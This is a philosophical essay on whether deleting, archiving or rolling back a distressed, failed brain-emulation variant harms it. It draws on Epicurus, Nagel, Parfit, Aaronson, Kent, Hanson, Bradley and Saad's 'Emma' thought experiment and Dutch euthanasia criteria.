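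The variant also loses control over how it comes back. In a thought experiment in Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025), a company keeps returning an emulation called Emma to earlier states of her mind. It finds that she does many office tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation, so it can start her in that state however long she has really been working. Anyone who can run a stored snapshot of the variant could do the same, choosing when it wakes, where it seems to be, and how much of its past it remembers.

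Now suppose that a custodian archives the panicking variant and nobody ever runs it again. Is that any different from death?

The variant experiences no difference between suspension and deletion. Its last conscious moment is the one before the halt, whether the custodian keeps the file for a thousand years or erases it that evening. If operators told a calm variant that they would store it but were certain never to wake it, it would have little reason to be grateful.

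But the variant is not dead while its snapshot survives, at least on Gilmore's account. DeGrazia distinguishes a permanent condition, which never ends, from an irreversible one, which cannot end. An endless pause is permanent, but it becomes irreversible only when the last readable copy is gone. So nobody can identify an endless pause while it is happening. A custodian in the tenth year might be sure that the variant will never run again, and a successor might restart it in the eleventh.

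An endless pause takes as much experience from the variant as death would, but "we are never going to revive it" is a prediction, and partly a decision, rather than a fact about the variant's condition. *Defining Death* distinguishes long-term suspended animation, which people already know how to reverse, from brain preservation, which they hope somebody will learn to reverse. An archived failed variant is a mixture of the two, because its operators know how to restart it but only hope that somebody will learn to do so without the panic.

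### Whether deletion can harm the variant

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the Greek philosopher Epicurus's argument as perhaps the most influential case against the idea that death harms the person who dies. Epicurus held that everything good or bad for us lies in sensation, which the dead lack. On his view, death comes only when we no longer exist, so there is never a time when anyone suffers from being dead.

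Epicurus's argument fits the deletion of a suspended variant better than it fits most human deaths. The variant is not ill or afraid, and it feels nothing before, during or after the erasure. If Epicurus was right, the operators can erase it without harming it.

If nonexistence can't be bad for the variant because nobody is left to be worse off, then it can't be good for the variant either, for the same reason, and deletion can't be called a kindness. Stopping the run was good for the variant because it ended an experience that would otherwise have continued, but erasing the file afterwards would do nothing for it.

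Most people reject Epicurus's conclusion because it implies that killing a happy person painlessly in her sleep does her no harm. The usual alternative is the deprivation account, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel defended in his 1970 essay "Death". On this account, death is bad for someone because it takes good things from them. Nagel argued that someone can suffer a misfortune without feeling it. One of his examples is a man whose friends betray him but who never finds out. Another is an intelligent adult whom a brain injury leaves in the mental condition of a contented infant. The second example applies directly to an edit that leaves a variant badly impaired but cheerful.

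On the deprivation account, it is not obvious when the dead person is worse off. One natural answer for a deleted variant is that it is worse off during the time it would otherwise have been running.

The comparison can be written as a formula:

**Loss from deletion = value of the variant's future if kept − value of its future if deleted**

A deleted variant has no further experiences, so the value of its future is zero. If the experiences it would otherwise have had are good overall, deletion takes more from the variant than it spares it. If they are bad overall, the reverse is true.

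Suppose a good day is worth 1 point to the memory variant and a day of panic is worth −20. These numbers are invented, and only their signs and rough proportions matter.

| What happens if the operators keep the variant | Value of its future | Loss from deletion |
|---|---|---|
| They run it unrepaired for 30 days, then stop for good | −600 | −600 |
| It panics for 5 days during repairs, then has 10,000 good days | −100 + 10,000 = 9,900 | 9,900 |
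| They store it and nobody runs it again | 0 | 0 |

The variant is in the same state in each row. If there is a working repair, deletion deprives it of about 27 good years. If there is no repair and the operators would otherwise run it anyway, deletion spares it a month of terror.

But if there is no repair, the operators have no reason to run the variant, so the alternative to deletion is storage. Compared with permanent storage, deletion neither deprives the variant of anything nor spares it anything. People who say that an incurable variant would be "better off deleted" are usually comparing deletion with the first row when they should be comparing it with the third. Deletion is better for the variant than storage only if somebody might run it and make it suffer. The chances of that and of a repair will vary from case to case.

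Nagel might object to the first row. According to the abstract of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he says that death is always an evil because continued life always makes good things accessible. This is hard to believe of a mind that does nothing but panic. The formula does not depend on his claim, since someone can agree that death is bad because of what it takes away and still think that some futures are not worth having. Bernard Williams, whom the entry sets against Nagel, thought that premature death is a misfortune but that living forever would be one too, because nobody could remain themselves and stay attached to life for that long. His worry could eventually apply to an emulation that never ages, but it is no reason to delete one after an hour.

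The zero in the third row has a more serious problem. A laboratory could produce it simply by deciding never to look for a repair, and then claim that deletion would take nothing from the variant. A doctor who has decided not to treat a patient can't use that decision as proof that the patient had no future. Deletion should be compared with what the operators could and ought to do. They therefore can't use the formula to work out what they owe the variant, because they need to know that before they can fill in the numbers.

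#### A future that belongs to somebody else

Jeff McMahan argued in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) that how bad death is for an individual depends on both the size of the lost future and how closely the individual is connected now, through things like memory, character and plans, to the one who would enjoy that future. He called the resulting stake a time-relative interest. The idea helps explain why many people think the death of a fetus is less bad for it than the death of a twenty-year-old is for her, even though the fetus loses more years.

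Even a failed variant that has existed for only an hour woke up with an adult's memories and plans for next week. Its interest in continuing should therefore be about as strong as an adult's, unlike that of a fetus.

A drastic repair could weaken that interest. Let *c* stand for the strength of the connection between the variant now and the repaired variant, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If the five days of panic come before the repair takes effect, the variant's stake in the second row is roughly:

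**−100 + 10,000*c***

If the engineers only weaken a few of the connections they had strengthened, *c* might be 0.9, and the variant would lose 8,900 points by being deleted. If they have to rebuild most of its personality, *c* might be 0.1, and the loss would be 900. At 0.01 the total is zero, and below that the present variant would go through five days of terror mainly for somebody else's benefit. The repaired person might be delighted to exist, but that wouldn't rescue the variant. So whether deletion harms the variant depends on how much of it would be left after a repair, as well as on whether a repair is possible.

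#### The objection from rights

On the accounts above, how bad it is to kill someone depends on how much they lose. Many people find that unacceptable as a complete theory, because murdering a man of eighty doesn't seem a lesser crime than murdering a man of forty. On a rights-based view, a person has a claim against being killed that is no weaker when their future would be short or bad. A negative number in the table would then not be enough to justify deletion. The operators would also need a reason why the variant's right did not apply, such as its consent.

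McMahan thought that time-relative interests determine how wrong it is to kill beings that fall short of being persons, while respect for persons makes killing any person equally wrong, other things being equal. The memory variant has the mind of a terrified adult, so it would count as a person, but a variant that had lost nearly all its capacity for thought might not. This is an uncomfortable result, because the laboratory's own edit would then have removed the variant's strongest protection, and engineers might make it permissible to delete a mind by damaging it badly enough.

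A right not to be killed also doesn't obviously include a right to storage at somebody else's expense. The laboratory might say that it would never erase anyone but is free to stop paying for storage. That would be a decent argument from a stranger who had found the file, but it is much weaker from the people who made the variant and put it in storage.

### Emma and the charge of wrongful destruction

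Bradley and Saad's thought experiment is about making AI systems safe, but much of it would apply to any laboratory that edits minds by trial and error. In 2080, a company called OpenMind builds Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is an average of all of them and barely coherent. The company adjusts her over the equivalent of several million years of brain activity until her thinking resembles dreaming or psychosis, and then for another million or so until she can think clearly.

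OpenMind then tests whether she would ever act against human interests. It puts her in staged situations, sometimes tricking her into believing she has escaped. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, changes her parameters and tests her again. Later it makes many copies of her and tests them together.

Although the story is about "Emma", Bradley and Saad argue that the process creates and destroys many distinct people. They allow that a person might survive some kinds of memory erasure, but OpenMind routinely deletes whole copies and leaves nothing behind. On ordinary moral views, destroying a person seriously wrongs them unless there is a special excuse, such as self-defence as a last resort. Bradley and Saad therefore include wrongful destruction among the ten wrongs that OpenMind would have to justify.

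Self-defence doesn't justify deleting the Emmas. The early ones were too confused to threaten anyone, and the later ones had done nothing yet. Bradley and Saad compare deleting the later ones to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could be misused. If Emma is more dangerous than a scientist, that is because OpenMind made her despite knowing the danger.

A failed variant is in some ways a clearer victim than Emma. It is doubtful that the earliest Emmas had beliefs or desires, so some may not have been people when the company deleted them. But the memory variant began as a copy of a working adult mind and could say that it was frightened.

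#### The defence that her life would be worse

Bradley and Saad think OpenMind's most promising defence is that continuing to exist would be worse for Emma than being destroyed, because of everything else the company does to her. They reply that OpenMind cannot use this defence as part of a strategy for answering all ten charges, because it would have to admit that it has made her life terrible. In admitting this, it would concede several of the other charges, including the infliction of suffering.

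This reply is correct, but it does not show that the defence fails on its own terms. Even if OpenMind admits to every other wrong, deletion could still be the least bad thing that can now happen to Emma, just as someone who has tortured a prisoner might be right that the prisoner needs morphine.

The better objection is that the defence compares deletion with the wrong alternative. OpenMind says that Emma is better off destroyed than living as she does, but the company controls how she lives. It could stop mistreating her or, if it couldn't do that, suspend her. The same objection applies to the memory variant. Its misfortune comes from running with a bad edit, and the operators have already stopped the run. To justify deletion, they would have to show that storage itself exposes the variant to something worse.

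Bradley and Saad are sceptical about storage too. They argue that saving backups of Emma would reduce the risk that OpenMind wrongfully destroys her, but would multiply wrongful creation. They also ask when the company should save a backup, and what would ensure that nobody wrongfully destroyed the backups in the end.

The point about creation seems overstated. On the view that a suspended being is neither alive nor dead, saving a snapshot does not add a conscious person to the world unless somebody also runs it. The obvious time to save a failed variant is when it is halted. But their question about the end of the process is a good one. A laboratory that archives a variant has only postponed the decision about deletion if it or its successor can erase the archive when money is short.

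### Whether it matters who caused the distress

A laboratory that has made a variant miserable is badly placed to cite that misery as its reason for deleting the variant. Bradley and Saad's treatment of self-defence suggests that people cannot justify destroying someone by pointing to a problem they created themselves. Self-defence concerns danger, however, and it is an open question whether the same rule applies to distress.

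When OpenMind pleads self-defence, it matters that the company created the threat, because it wants to protect other people at Emma's expense. That objection probably does not apply in full when operators say that a variant would suffer, because they are appealing to the variant's own interests, which are the same whoever caused the suffering. If a surgeon's mistake leaves a patient dying in pain, the patient's claim to relief is no weaker because the surgeon was at fault. A rule that forbade the laboratory to do what was best for the variant would harm the variant because of the laboratory's mistake.

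Responsibility matters more for what the laboratory must do first. A stranger who found the snapshot might reasonably say that a repair would cost too much, but the laboratory can't say that so easily, because it took the risk knowingly and for its own purposes. It ought to pay for a serious attempt to find a repair, and for safe storage in the meantime. So the laboratory can't set the first term of the formula to zero merely because a better future for the variant would be expensive.

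Later successes do not make up for harm to earlier variants. If the edit goes wrong in forty variants and the forty-first has a superb memory and a happy life, the first forty are no better off. Bradley and Saad make the same point about compensating later Emmas for what happened to earlier ones, since a generous gift to a stranger does not repair a theft from someone else. They also quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's observation that paying back a colleague you robbed doesn't erase the fact that you robbed her. So even a variant that the engineers repair completely could have a legitimate complaint about its hour of panic.

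The laboratory might answer that the variant has nothing to complain about, because it would never have existed without the experiment. OpenMind makes a similar excuse, that Emma's life is good on balance and the realistic alternative was not to create her. Bradley and Saad doubt that benefits can cancel wrongs even when the life is good. The excuse is weaker still for a failed variant, because the pleasant memories it woke up with came from the volunteer's life and nearly everything it experienced after the edit was terror.

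The people who caused the distress have their own reasons to prefer deletion. It would save money and remove both the evidence of a failed experiment and a possible future complainant. They may still be right that the variant is beyond repair, but a second team with nothing to gain should examine the snapshot before anyone believes them. The team can do this only if the laboratory hasn't already erased the snapshot.

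## Whether surviving copies make deletion less serious

The base emulation is still running, and it remembers the same childhood and marriage and has the same sense of humour as the memory variant. A laboratory might therefore argue that, if death is the loss of a person's memories and character, nobody dies when it deletes the variant.

Surviving copies clearly make deletion less serious when they are identical snapshots. If the operators hold three snapshots of the halted variant, erasing two takes nothing from anyone, since they can resume the same variant from the third. But they could not bring the variant back from the base emulation it was copied from, because the base contains nothing that happened to the variant after the copying.

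### Restoring from backup

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) takes a position close to the laboratory's in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*. He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner. He thinks it is worse the more valuable the thing is, the longer it took to create and the harder it is to replace. Deleting an emulation that has other copies is therefore "at worst like property damage", because somebody can restore it from a backup. He thinks courts should treat deleting the last copy as murder, because it deprives society of an irreplaceable store of knowledge and experience.

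It is unclear how firmly Aaronson holds to this rule. His essay is mainly about free will, and explores the idea that unknowable quantum details might make human brains impossible to predict or copy perfectly, though he says he remains sceptical of it. He offers the rule about copies in reply to the objection that this idea would give people an excuse to kill emulations, which anyone can copy. He calls the reply consistent and moral, and likes that nobody has to find out whether emulations are conscious before applying it. He seems to mean it, but he gives it only a few paragraphs, and elsewhere in the essay he leaves a similar case open. A climber makes backups of herself before a dangerous trip, comes home unharmed, and finds the backups an expensive nuisance. Aaronson asks whether destroying them would be murder, suicide or neither.

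A failed variant has had experiences that its surviving copies lack. It is like a climber who leaves a copy of herself at home. If she dies in a fall, the copy can carry on as though she had never left. That might comfort her family, but it wouldn't entitle anyone to kill her, and the survival of other copies likewise doesn't entitle anyone to delete the variant.

Aaronson's rule also measures the wrong of deletion by what other people lose. Society loses almost nothing, apart from some experimental data, when a laboratory erases an hour of panic. By the same measure, murdering a dull hermit would be a lesser crime than murdering a great scientist, which few people would accept.

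### Lives that repeat

In *Replication Ethics*, the physicist Adrian Kent asks what creating extra copies is worth. Suppose a laboratory can scan dying 21-year-olds and let them live on as emulations in rich simulated worlds that nobody outside observes. It can run *N* different people once each, or run one of them, Alice, through exactly the same life *N* times. If each life has value *V*, both choices are worth *NV*, and repeating Alice is probably cheaper.

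Kent finds it hard to believe that *N* identical Alices are worth as much as *N* different people. He calls the view that they are worth less "replication inferiority". "Replication futility" is the stronger view that they are worth no more than one Alice. He says he might be glad of an extra year as an emulation, but at best slightly gladder to hear that other emulations would repeat the same year exactly.

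A second run that differs only slightly from the first, such as one in which a single pixel of Alice's vision is briefly the wrong shade, should not be worth far more than an exact repeat. Kent therefore asks whether anyone could define a distance *d*(*L*, *L*′) between two lives and use it to limit how much the second life adds to the first. He doesn't supply the measure, and he says he has no fully satisfactory answer to the larger question.

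If replication futility is true, stopping one of two Alices who are running identically might not harm Alice, because the same experiences continue in the other. But Kent's Alices share a future as well as a past, while the memory variant and the base share only a past. Since the copying, the variant has been terrified while the base has carried on as normal, so their lives as emulations are very different by any sensible measure.

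Kent's argument applies better to two failed variants that received the same edit and panicked in nearly the same way. But it then has the ugly implication that running the experiment forty times would be hardly worse than running it once, because if repeating a good life adds nothing, repeating an hour of terror presumably adds nothing either.

Ending a second Alice once she exists is also different from declining to create her. Killing a twin is as serious as killing an only child, even though nobody has a duty to have twins.

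### One person becomes two

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument that a copy can make one's own death much less bad. In the Branch-Line Case, a thought experiment from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a machine on Earth scans a man and builds an exact Replica of him on Mars. The man stays on Earth and has only a few days to live. The two can talk, and Parfit accepts that they are different people, since the Replica feels nothing when the man pinches himself. In a later version, Parfit (1987) has the Replica promise to look after the man's children and write the book he had planned. Parfit says the man's prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, though most people would think it almost as bad as ordinary death.

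His reason comes from another case, which *Personal identity and division* (Speaks 2018) sets out for students. Surgeons transplant each half of Parfit's brain into a different body, and both people wake up with his memories and character. It would be arbitrary to say that he is one of them rather than the other, and he can't be both, because they are two people. So Parfit concludes that he is neither. Yet he would have survived if only one transplant had worked, and it seems absurd that he should die because the second one worked too.

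Speaks illustrates this by supposing that each transplant has a 0.6 chance of success. If the patient has only one, his chance of surviving as a single person is 0.6. If he has both, the chance that exactly one succeeds is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so someone who cared only about identity would refuse the second operation. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.84, and nearly everybody would want both. Parfit infers that what matters is psychological continuity, meaning the links of memory, intention and character that connect a person to somebody later. Unlike identity, these links can connect one person to two people at once.

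Kent accepts that this may be the best view available, but warns that a future science of consciousness might discover further facts that people think relevant. He draws an analogy with fatherhood. Before anyone knew about DNA, a careful thinker might have said that being a child's father just meant acting as the father and being accepted as such by others. Genetics then added the fact of genetic parentage, which many people care about.

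#### Two people from the start

The philosopher David Lewis described division differently. According to Parfit, Lewis held that two people existed all along and shared their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they separate. On this view, the variant and the base are each a complete person with the volunteer's childhood, and the variant's life also includes an hour of panic. Deleting the variant would therefore end one of these two people, and the base's survival would be no more relevant than a brother's.

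#### Survival by degrees

In *The unimportance of identity*, Parfit argues that survival can be more or less complete, because the links between two minds can be many or few. People usually assume instead that somebody in pain tomorrow either is me or isn't, and "cannot be partly me". Parfit replies that this would be true if each of us were an indivisible soul, but that we have no good evidence of that.

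The base and the variant have no such links directly between them. Parfit (1993) points out that psychological continuity is transitive only when traced in one direction through time. Two branches can therefore each be continuous with the original without being continuous with each other. The base preserves the person the variant used to be, and how much this helps depends on how much the variant has changed since they branched.

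### Forgetting a party

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) predicts an economy in which emulations do most of the work and most emulations are temporary copies, deleted after a short task. He expects them to see such a copy as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember, and not to regard its deletion as death.

In a talk on the book, Hanson compares such a copy to a party guest who starts the evening by taking a drug that will stop her from remembering it. Near the end of the party, she could think of herself as a new creature about to die, or as someone who will be there tomorrow as usual, with no memory of tonight. Hanson predicts that a copy sent to stand in a queue would take the second attitude, "not because it's philosophically correct" but because it helps emulations get along in a competitive world.

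Hanson doesn't claim that the copies would be right not to object to deletion. If the economy favours minds that don't object, their cheerfulness is poor evidence that deletion does them no harm. The survivors' memories are also poor evidence. Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working two hours a day for twenty years. Each day, a thousand copies of him each did a two-hour job, and only one continued to the next day. The surviving plumber would describe a life of leisure, but the 999 copies that ended each day can't give their accounts.

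The comparison with forgetting also fails for the copy that ends. Unlike the party guest, who wakes up with a gap in her memory, the deleted copy never wakes up. The emulation that carries on hasn't forgotten anything either, because it was never in the queue and so never had the experience that was lost.

Parfit's own version of the comparison is more careful. He had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half-hour. During that half-hour, he wrote, his relation to himself the next day was in some respects like a relation to another person. If he solved a practical problem then, he had to leave himself a letter about it. Speaks observes that the prospect of taking such a pill is not terrifying, and suggests that we should feel much the same about dying while a replica lives on.

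Speaks admits one difference, which is that a person and his replica exist at the same time. He thinks this hardly matters, because the same overlap occurs in another of Parfit's examples, in which a student divides his mind for ten minutes to try two solutions to an exam question. But the student then reunites his mind and keeps the work of both halves, while a deleted variant never rejoins its base.

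### Ten minutes and six months

Suppose a laboratory copies one base emulation twice and edits both copies. The first panics immediately, and the operators halt it after ten minutes. The second lives contentedly for five months, learns the cello and makes a close friend. It then begins to feel constant dread, so the operators halt it at the end of the sixth month. The base is still running, and the laboratory proposes to delete both variants.

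| View | Deleting the ten-minute variant | Deleting the six-month variant |
|---|---|---|
| Aaronson's rule | Destroys ten minutes of thought, which is close to property damage | Destroys six months of knowledge that nobody can restore from the base, which is closer to murder |
| Parfit's view that identity is not what matters | Ends a very short branch, much as sleep does after the pill | Ends a branch much longer than the man's few days, with plans and a friendship that the base lacks |
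| Lewis's overlapping persons | Ends a whole person | Ends a whole person |
| Survival by degrees | Loses a little, if the edit was small | Loses more |
| Hanson's forgetting | Ten minutes that nobody will remember | Half a year that nobody will remember |

Most of these views treat the second deletion as worse, and that seems right. But the table lists only what each variant has accumulated so far. On the deprivation account from the previous section, deletion also takes away the variant's future, and the surviving base makes up for much less of that loss than it first seems to.

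Let *F* be the value of a variant's future if the laboratory keeps it, and *B* the value of the base's future. Suppose, following Parfit, that the base's future also counts for the variant, in proportion to *s*, the share of the variant's psychology that the base has.

**If the laboratory keeps the variant: *F* + *sB***

**If it deletes the variant: *sB***

**Loss from deletion: *F***

The base's future doesn't affect the comparison because the base will have it whether or not the variant is deleted. If a repaired variant would enjoy 10,000 good days, deletion deprives it of those days whether *s* is 0.99 or 0.1.

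This is easy to miss in the Branch-Line Case because the man is dying anyway. His own *F* is a few days, and nobody can extend it, so the Replica's forty years are very good news for him. A laboratory that compares its variant to that man has assumed that the variant has no future of its own. If there is no hope of repairing the variant, its *F* is zero whether or not the base survives.

The laboratory can still argue that deletion is a smaller loss because a second future is worth less to somebody who already has one. Parfit seems to believe this. He says division would double the years he had left, but still rates it about as good as ordinary survival. Kent remarks that Parfit never explains why the doubling should count for so little. Parfit's answer to people who think of division as death was "Two does not equal zero", but he is much less clear about whether two futures are worth more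 than one, which is what someone deciding whether to delete a variant needs to know.

Surviving copies spare other people much of the harm of deletion. The volunteer's partner is not bereaved, and the base can keep any promise the volunteer made before the copying. The six-month variant's friend still suffers a loss, because the base has never met them.

### Whether an edited variant is a copy

The arguments for treating deletion lightly rely on unedited copies. Parfit's Replica is exactly like him, and Aaronson's backups can restore exactly what somebody deleted. Hanson assumes for simplicity that nobody knows how to edit an emulation. In his scenario, operators can copy an emulation, erase it, or change its speed, but they can't give it another person's holiday memories. Kent allows for only small glitches with no lasting consequences.

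The edit makes a failed variant different from its base from the start, so the time since copying is a poor guide to how far the two have diverged. Suppose the edit left the ten-minute variant unable to feel affection for anyone and made it see a threat in every face. It would still have the volunteer's memories, but it might have less in common with the base than the six-month variant does. Parfit thinks any cause of psychological continuity is good enough, so he wouldn't object that the change was artificial. He would ask how much of the volunteer's memory, character and intentions had survived.

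The laboratory might answer that the base lacks only the damage, and nobody has a duty to preserve damage. This is its best argument for deleting the ten-minute variant, which had no time to acquire anything else. But imagine that a woman has been severely anxious since a recent stroke, and that a scan from the week before contains everything about her except the anxiety and a few bad days. Very few people would conclude that they could kill her and run the scan. Her anxiety is a reason to treat her, and she is the one who would benefit from the treatment.

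For the six-month variant the answer is false, because the cello and the friendship are not damage. If an edit changes a variant so much that it is hardly a copy of the base, the base can't replace it. The variant's own snapshot is then the last copy, and under Aaronson's rule erasing it would be murder.

### Going back to an earlier snapshot

Besides pausing, archiving or deleting a variant, the operators can load a snapshot from before the distress began and continue from there. Hanson expects emulations to be able to afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time, so a calm state might well be available. The memory variant did well on its first tests, so a snapshot from those minutes would hold a mind that was not yet afraid, but the engineers would have to correct the faulty edit in it before running it.

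Loading an earlier snapshot of a terrified emulation would not calm the terrified mind. If it worked, it would look like a rescue, because within minutes the staff would be talking to the same person, who would feel fine. But the terrified mind's state is in the later snapshot, and if the operators overwrite that file, they delete that mind. Loading the old snapshot harms no one by itself, and the operators can keep both files. If the software restores one and erases the other with a single command, the deletion would be very easy to overlook.

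How bad this is depends on the views above and on how far back the operators go. Going back ten minutes is comparable to taking Parfit's sleeping pill, which many people would choose to do. On Lewis's view, though, even this ends one person and gives the relief to another who did not yet need it. Going back six months is much harder to defend on any of these views, because it erases the friendship as well as the dread. Restoring a snapshot from the end of the fifth month, if the operators saved one, would erase less.

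Short returns can also add up. A laboratory might run a variant for ten minutes, see it panic, return it to its earlier state and try another adjustment. If it did this 500 times, the panic would total about 83 hours. The final variant would remember none of it and, like Hanson's plumber, would sincerely report that everything had gone well. Reviewers would need the log of every run, because the survivor's account would cover only the last one.

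The letter Parfit had to write to himself suggests one modest safeguard. Before restoring the earlier file, the operators could ask the variant what it wants its earlier self to know, and pass the message on. The ten-minute variant would probably be too frightened to answer. The six-month variant could tell its earlier self about the friend, and might also ask the operators to keep the later file.

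## When deletion could count as euthanasia

A laboratory might accept that a surviving base does not make up for deleting a variant, but still defend the deletion as an act of mercy. In *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, Francesca Minerva and Anders Sandberg (2017) define euthanasia as a medical act that painlessly ends the life of a person with unbearable, prolonged and incurable suffering, to spare her that suffering. Because this definition includes the purpose of the act, a laboratory that erases a variant to save on storage or get rid of an embarrassing result is not performing euthanasia, even if the erasure is painless and the variant was miserable.

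A laboratory may well want to delete a variant both for the variant's sake and to save money. To find out which motive was decisive, we could ask whether the laboratory would still delete the variant if a trustworthy institution offered to store the snapshot for free. If it would accept the offer, the decisive motive was saving money.

### The Dutch criteria

Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless a physician performs it and meets six due-care criteria, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Is euthanasia allowed*. Five regional committees of physicians, lawyers and ethicists, the Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie (RTE), check every reported case. The RTE's *EuthanasieCode* (2026) explains how the committees interpret the criteria.

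None of this law covers emulations. But Sandberg's conditional gives an emulation the same protection as its human counterpart, so the criteria show roughly what a laboratory would have to prove. The fact that an emulation could run for centuries would not be an obstacle, because the patient does not have to be dying and the committees attach no weight to life expectancy.

The patient must make a voluntary and well-considered request, which can be oral. Nobody can make it for him, not even a legal representative who could consent to an operation on his behalf. He must be competent, meaning he can communicate about the request, understand the medical facts, grasp his situation and the alternatives, and explain why he wants to die. The request cannot be impulsive, though he may have some hesitation.

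The memory variant could not say what it feared, so it would fail this test. The six-month variant, which lived contentedly until constant dread set in, might pass. Its dread resembles a psychiatric illness, and the RTE expect doctors to be very cautious with psychiatric patients. The doctor must make sure that the illness has not impaired the patient's judgement, and must consult an independent psychiatrist. The RTE do not exclude these patients, however. In 2016 they found that doctors had met all the criteria in two such cases, those of a woman in her forties and a man in his thirties.

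The suffering must be unbearable and have no prospect of improvement. Patients differ in what they can bear, so the doctor has to understand why this patient finds the suffering unbearable. The prospect of improvement is more objective, and depends on whether any treatment could cure the condition or at least make it bearable. Few people would doubt that the memory variant's panic was unbearable, but an hour of failed attempts to calm it is poor evidence that nobody ever could.

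The halt creates a bigger problem, because patients must experience their suffering and a patient in a coma experiences nothing. In principle, therefore, a doctor cannot perform euthanasia on him, even if his family find his condition degrading. A halted variant also experiences nothing. The RTE allow an exception to this rule. If a patient asks for euthanasia and his doctors then put him into a reversible coma, it would be cruel to wake him just so that he could confirm he was suffering. A variant that asked for deletion before the halt is in much the same position, but the memory variant never asked.

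The doctor and patient must also agree that there is no reasonable alternative. The committees prefer a less drastic option if it would end or greatly reduce the suffering. An alternative is reasonable if it substantially reduces the suffering, works within a reasonable time, and has benefits that justify its burdens. Patients don't have to try every conceivable treatment. Suspension meets the first two conditions better than any drug could, because it ends all of the variant's suffering immediately. Anyone who favours deletion therefore has to argue that the burdens of storage are too great.

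Before acting, the doctor must consult an independent physician, who sees the patient and writes a report. This consultant must have no personal, organisational, hierarchical or financial tie to the doctor, and the RTE prefers one assigned at random from a duty roster. A doctor who disagrees with the report may go ahead if he has good reasons, or consult someone else, but he should not keep consulting people until one agrees with him. By this standard, a variant's reviewer could not be paid by the laboratory. An outside reviewer couldn't interview a halted variant without restarting its panic, but Dutch consultants face a similar difficulty with patients who can no longer communicate. They rely on observation, medical records and conversations with people who know the patient, and a variant's reviewer would have a recording of the whole run.

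The other two criteria require the doctor to make sure that the patient understands his condition and prospects, and to carry out the euthanasia with proper medical care. If the drugs fail, the doctor has to repeat the whole procedure with a spare set. A laboratory that finds a forgotten backup after deleting a variant would similarly have to finish the deletion.

The committees examine a case only after the patient has died, and they find nothing to question in about 95 per cent of reports. Reviewing after deletion would work badly, because a laboratory that keeps everything needed for a replay has not finally deleted the variant, and one that destroys the log leaves reviewers much less to examine. The reviewers should therefore examine the case before the variant is deleted. Waiting for them does almost no harm to a halted variant, though it would be terrible for a patient in agony.

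### Suspension has already ended the suffering

Doctors perform euthanasia because they have no acceptable way to stop a patient's suffering while keeping the patient alive. Once operators have halted a variant, they have already stopped its suffering without deleting it, so they can't defend deletion as relief.

Minerva and Sandberg make a similar argument about people who want cryonics. Thomas Donaldson, who had a malignant brain tumour, sued in California in 1990 for the right to be cryopreserved before the tumour destroyed parts of his brain. He lost, but the cancer went into remission, and he did not undergo the procedure until 2006. Kim Suozzi learned that she had brain cancer at 22. Cryopreservation can legally begin only after death, so she stopped eating and drinking, and died 11 days later.

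For such patients, Minerva and Sandberg propose "cryothanasia", in which a doctor would stop the patient's vital functions early enough to preserve the patient well. They argue that it is better than euthanasia because it also ends the suffering but leaves a chance of further life. In their view, patients who ask for euthanasia want their suffering to end, and death is only a side effect of how doctors end it. They conclude that the usual objections to euthanasia do not apply to cryothanasia, because the doctor intends to prolong the patient's life, and that it could be legal even where euthanasia is not.

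The argument is stronger for variants than for frozen patients, because only the repair is uncertain and not the revival.

Minerva and Sandberg think that the best objection to cryothanasia is perhaps that cryonics is unlikely to work. On this view, a doctor who offers it is like someone who lets people jump off a cliff in the belief that they will become immortal. They reply that nobody can estimate the chance with any confidence, and that even a small chance can be worth taking if the patient has little left to lose. Their rule is that cryothanasia is rational when:

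**life given up < chance of success × life gained**

The paper measures life in quality-adjusted years, so a year in poor health counts for less than one in good health. A patient could rationally give up to a tenth of a year for a 1 per cent chance of 10 more good years. For the same chance of 80 more years, the limit is 0.8 years, although the paper gives it as 8, presumably by mistake.

A halted variant loses nothing by being stored, because the alternative is deletion. By this reasoning, any chance of repair justifies keeping it.

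Another objection is that preservation is futile. Minerva and Sandberg answer that a treatment is futile when evidence shows that it is unlikely to help. Such evidence is missing for cryonics, so they would call it experimental. They add that predictions of failure can be self-fulfilling, because people who expect failure don't do the research. A laboratory that stops looking for a repair because it expects to fail can make its prediction come true in the same way.

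One answer to the objection that cryonics takes resources from other patients is that the frozen patient pays for the procedure privately, and storage requires little more than regular refills of liquid nitrogen. This answer applies less well to an emulation variant, which has no money and depends on the laboratory to pay for its storage.

Their rule leaves out the possibility that revival could be worse than death. Minerva and Sandberg do consider a patient who wakes with no memory of her former life, and judge even this no worse than dying. They argue that in ordinary cryonics the disease has already done all the harm that could occur, so the gamble is always worth taking. That may be a fair assumption about a body in liquid nitrogen, since anyone able to revive it could probably also cure it. It is false of a failed variant, because anyone with the file and a suitable computer could run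 it again without repairing it.

### Refusing storage

A person could reasonably refuse storage because only deleting every copy rules out harm from a later revival. Gizmodo warned that people might copy digital minds illegally, and a thief who ran the memory variant could keep it in panic for years. A well-meaning custodian might revive it with a repair that doesn't work, or wake it in a century when it knows nobody.

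Even a small risk could outweigh a good chance of recovery. In the earlier example, a successful repair was worth 9,900 points to the variant and a day of panic was worth −20. With a 10 per cent chance of repair, storage has an expected benefit of 990 points. If a thief ran the unrepaired variant for ten years, the loss would be about 73,000 points, so a chance of theft above 1.4 per cent would give storage a negative expected value. If the thief ran it for only 30 days, the loss would be 600 points, which is less than the expected benefit even if theft were certain. The decision therefore depends heavily on how long the worst outcome might last, which nobody can know in advance.

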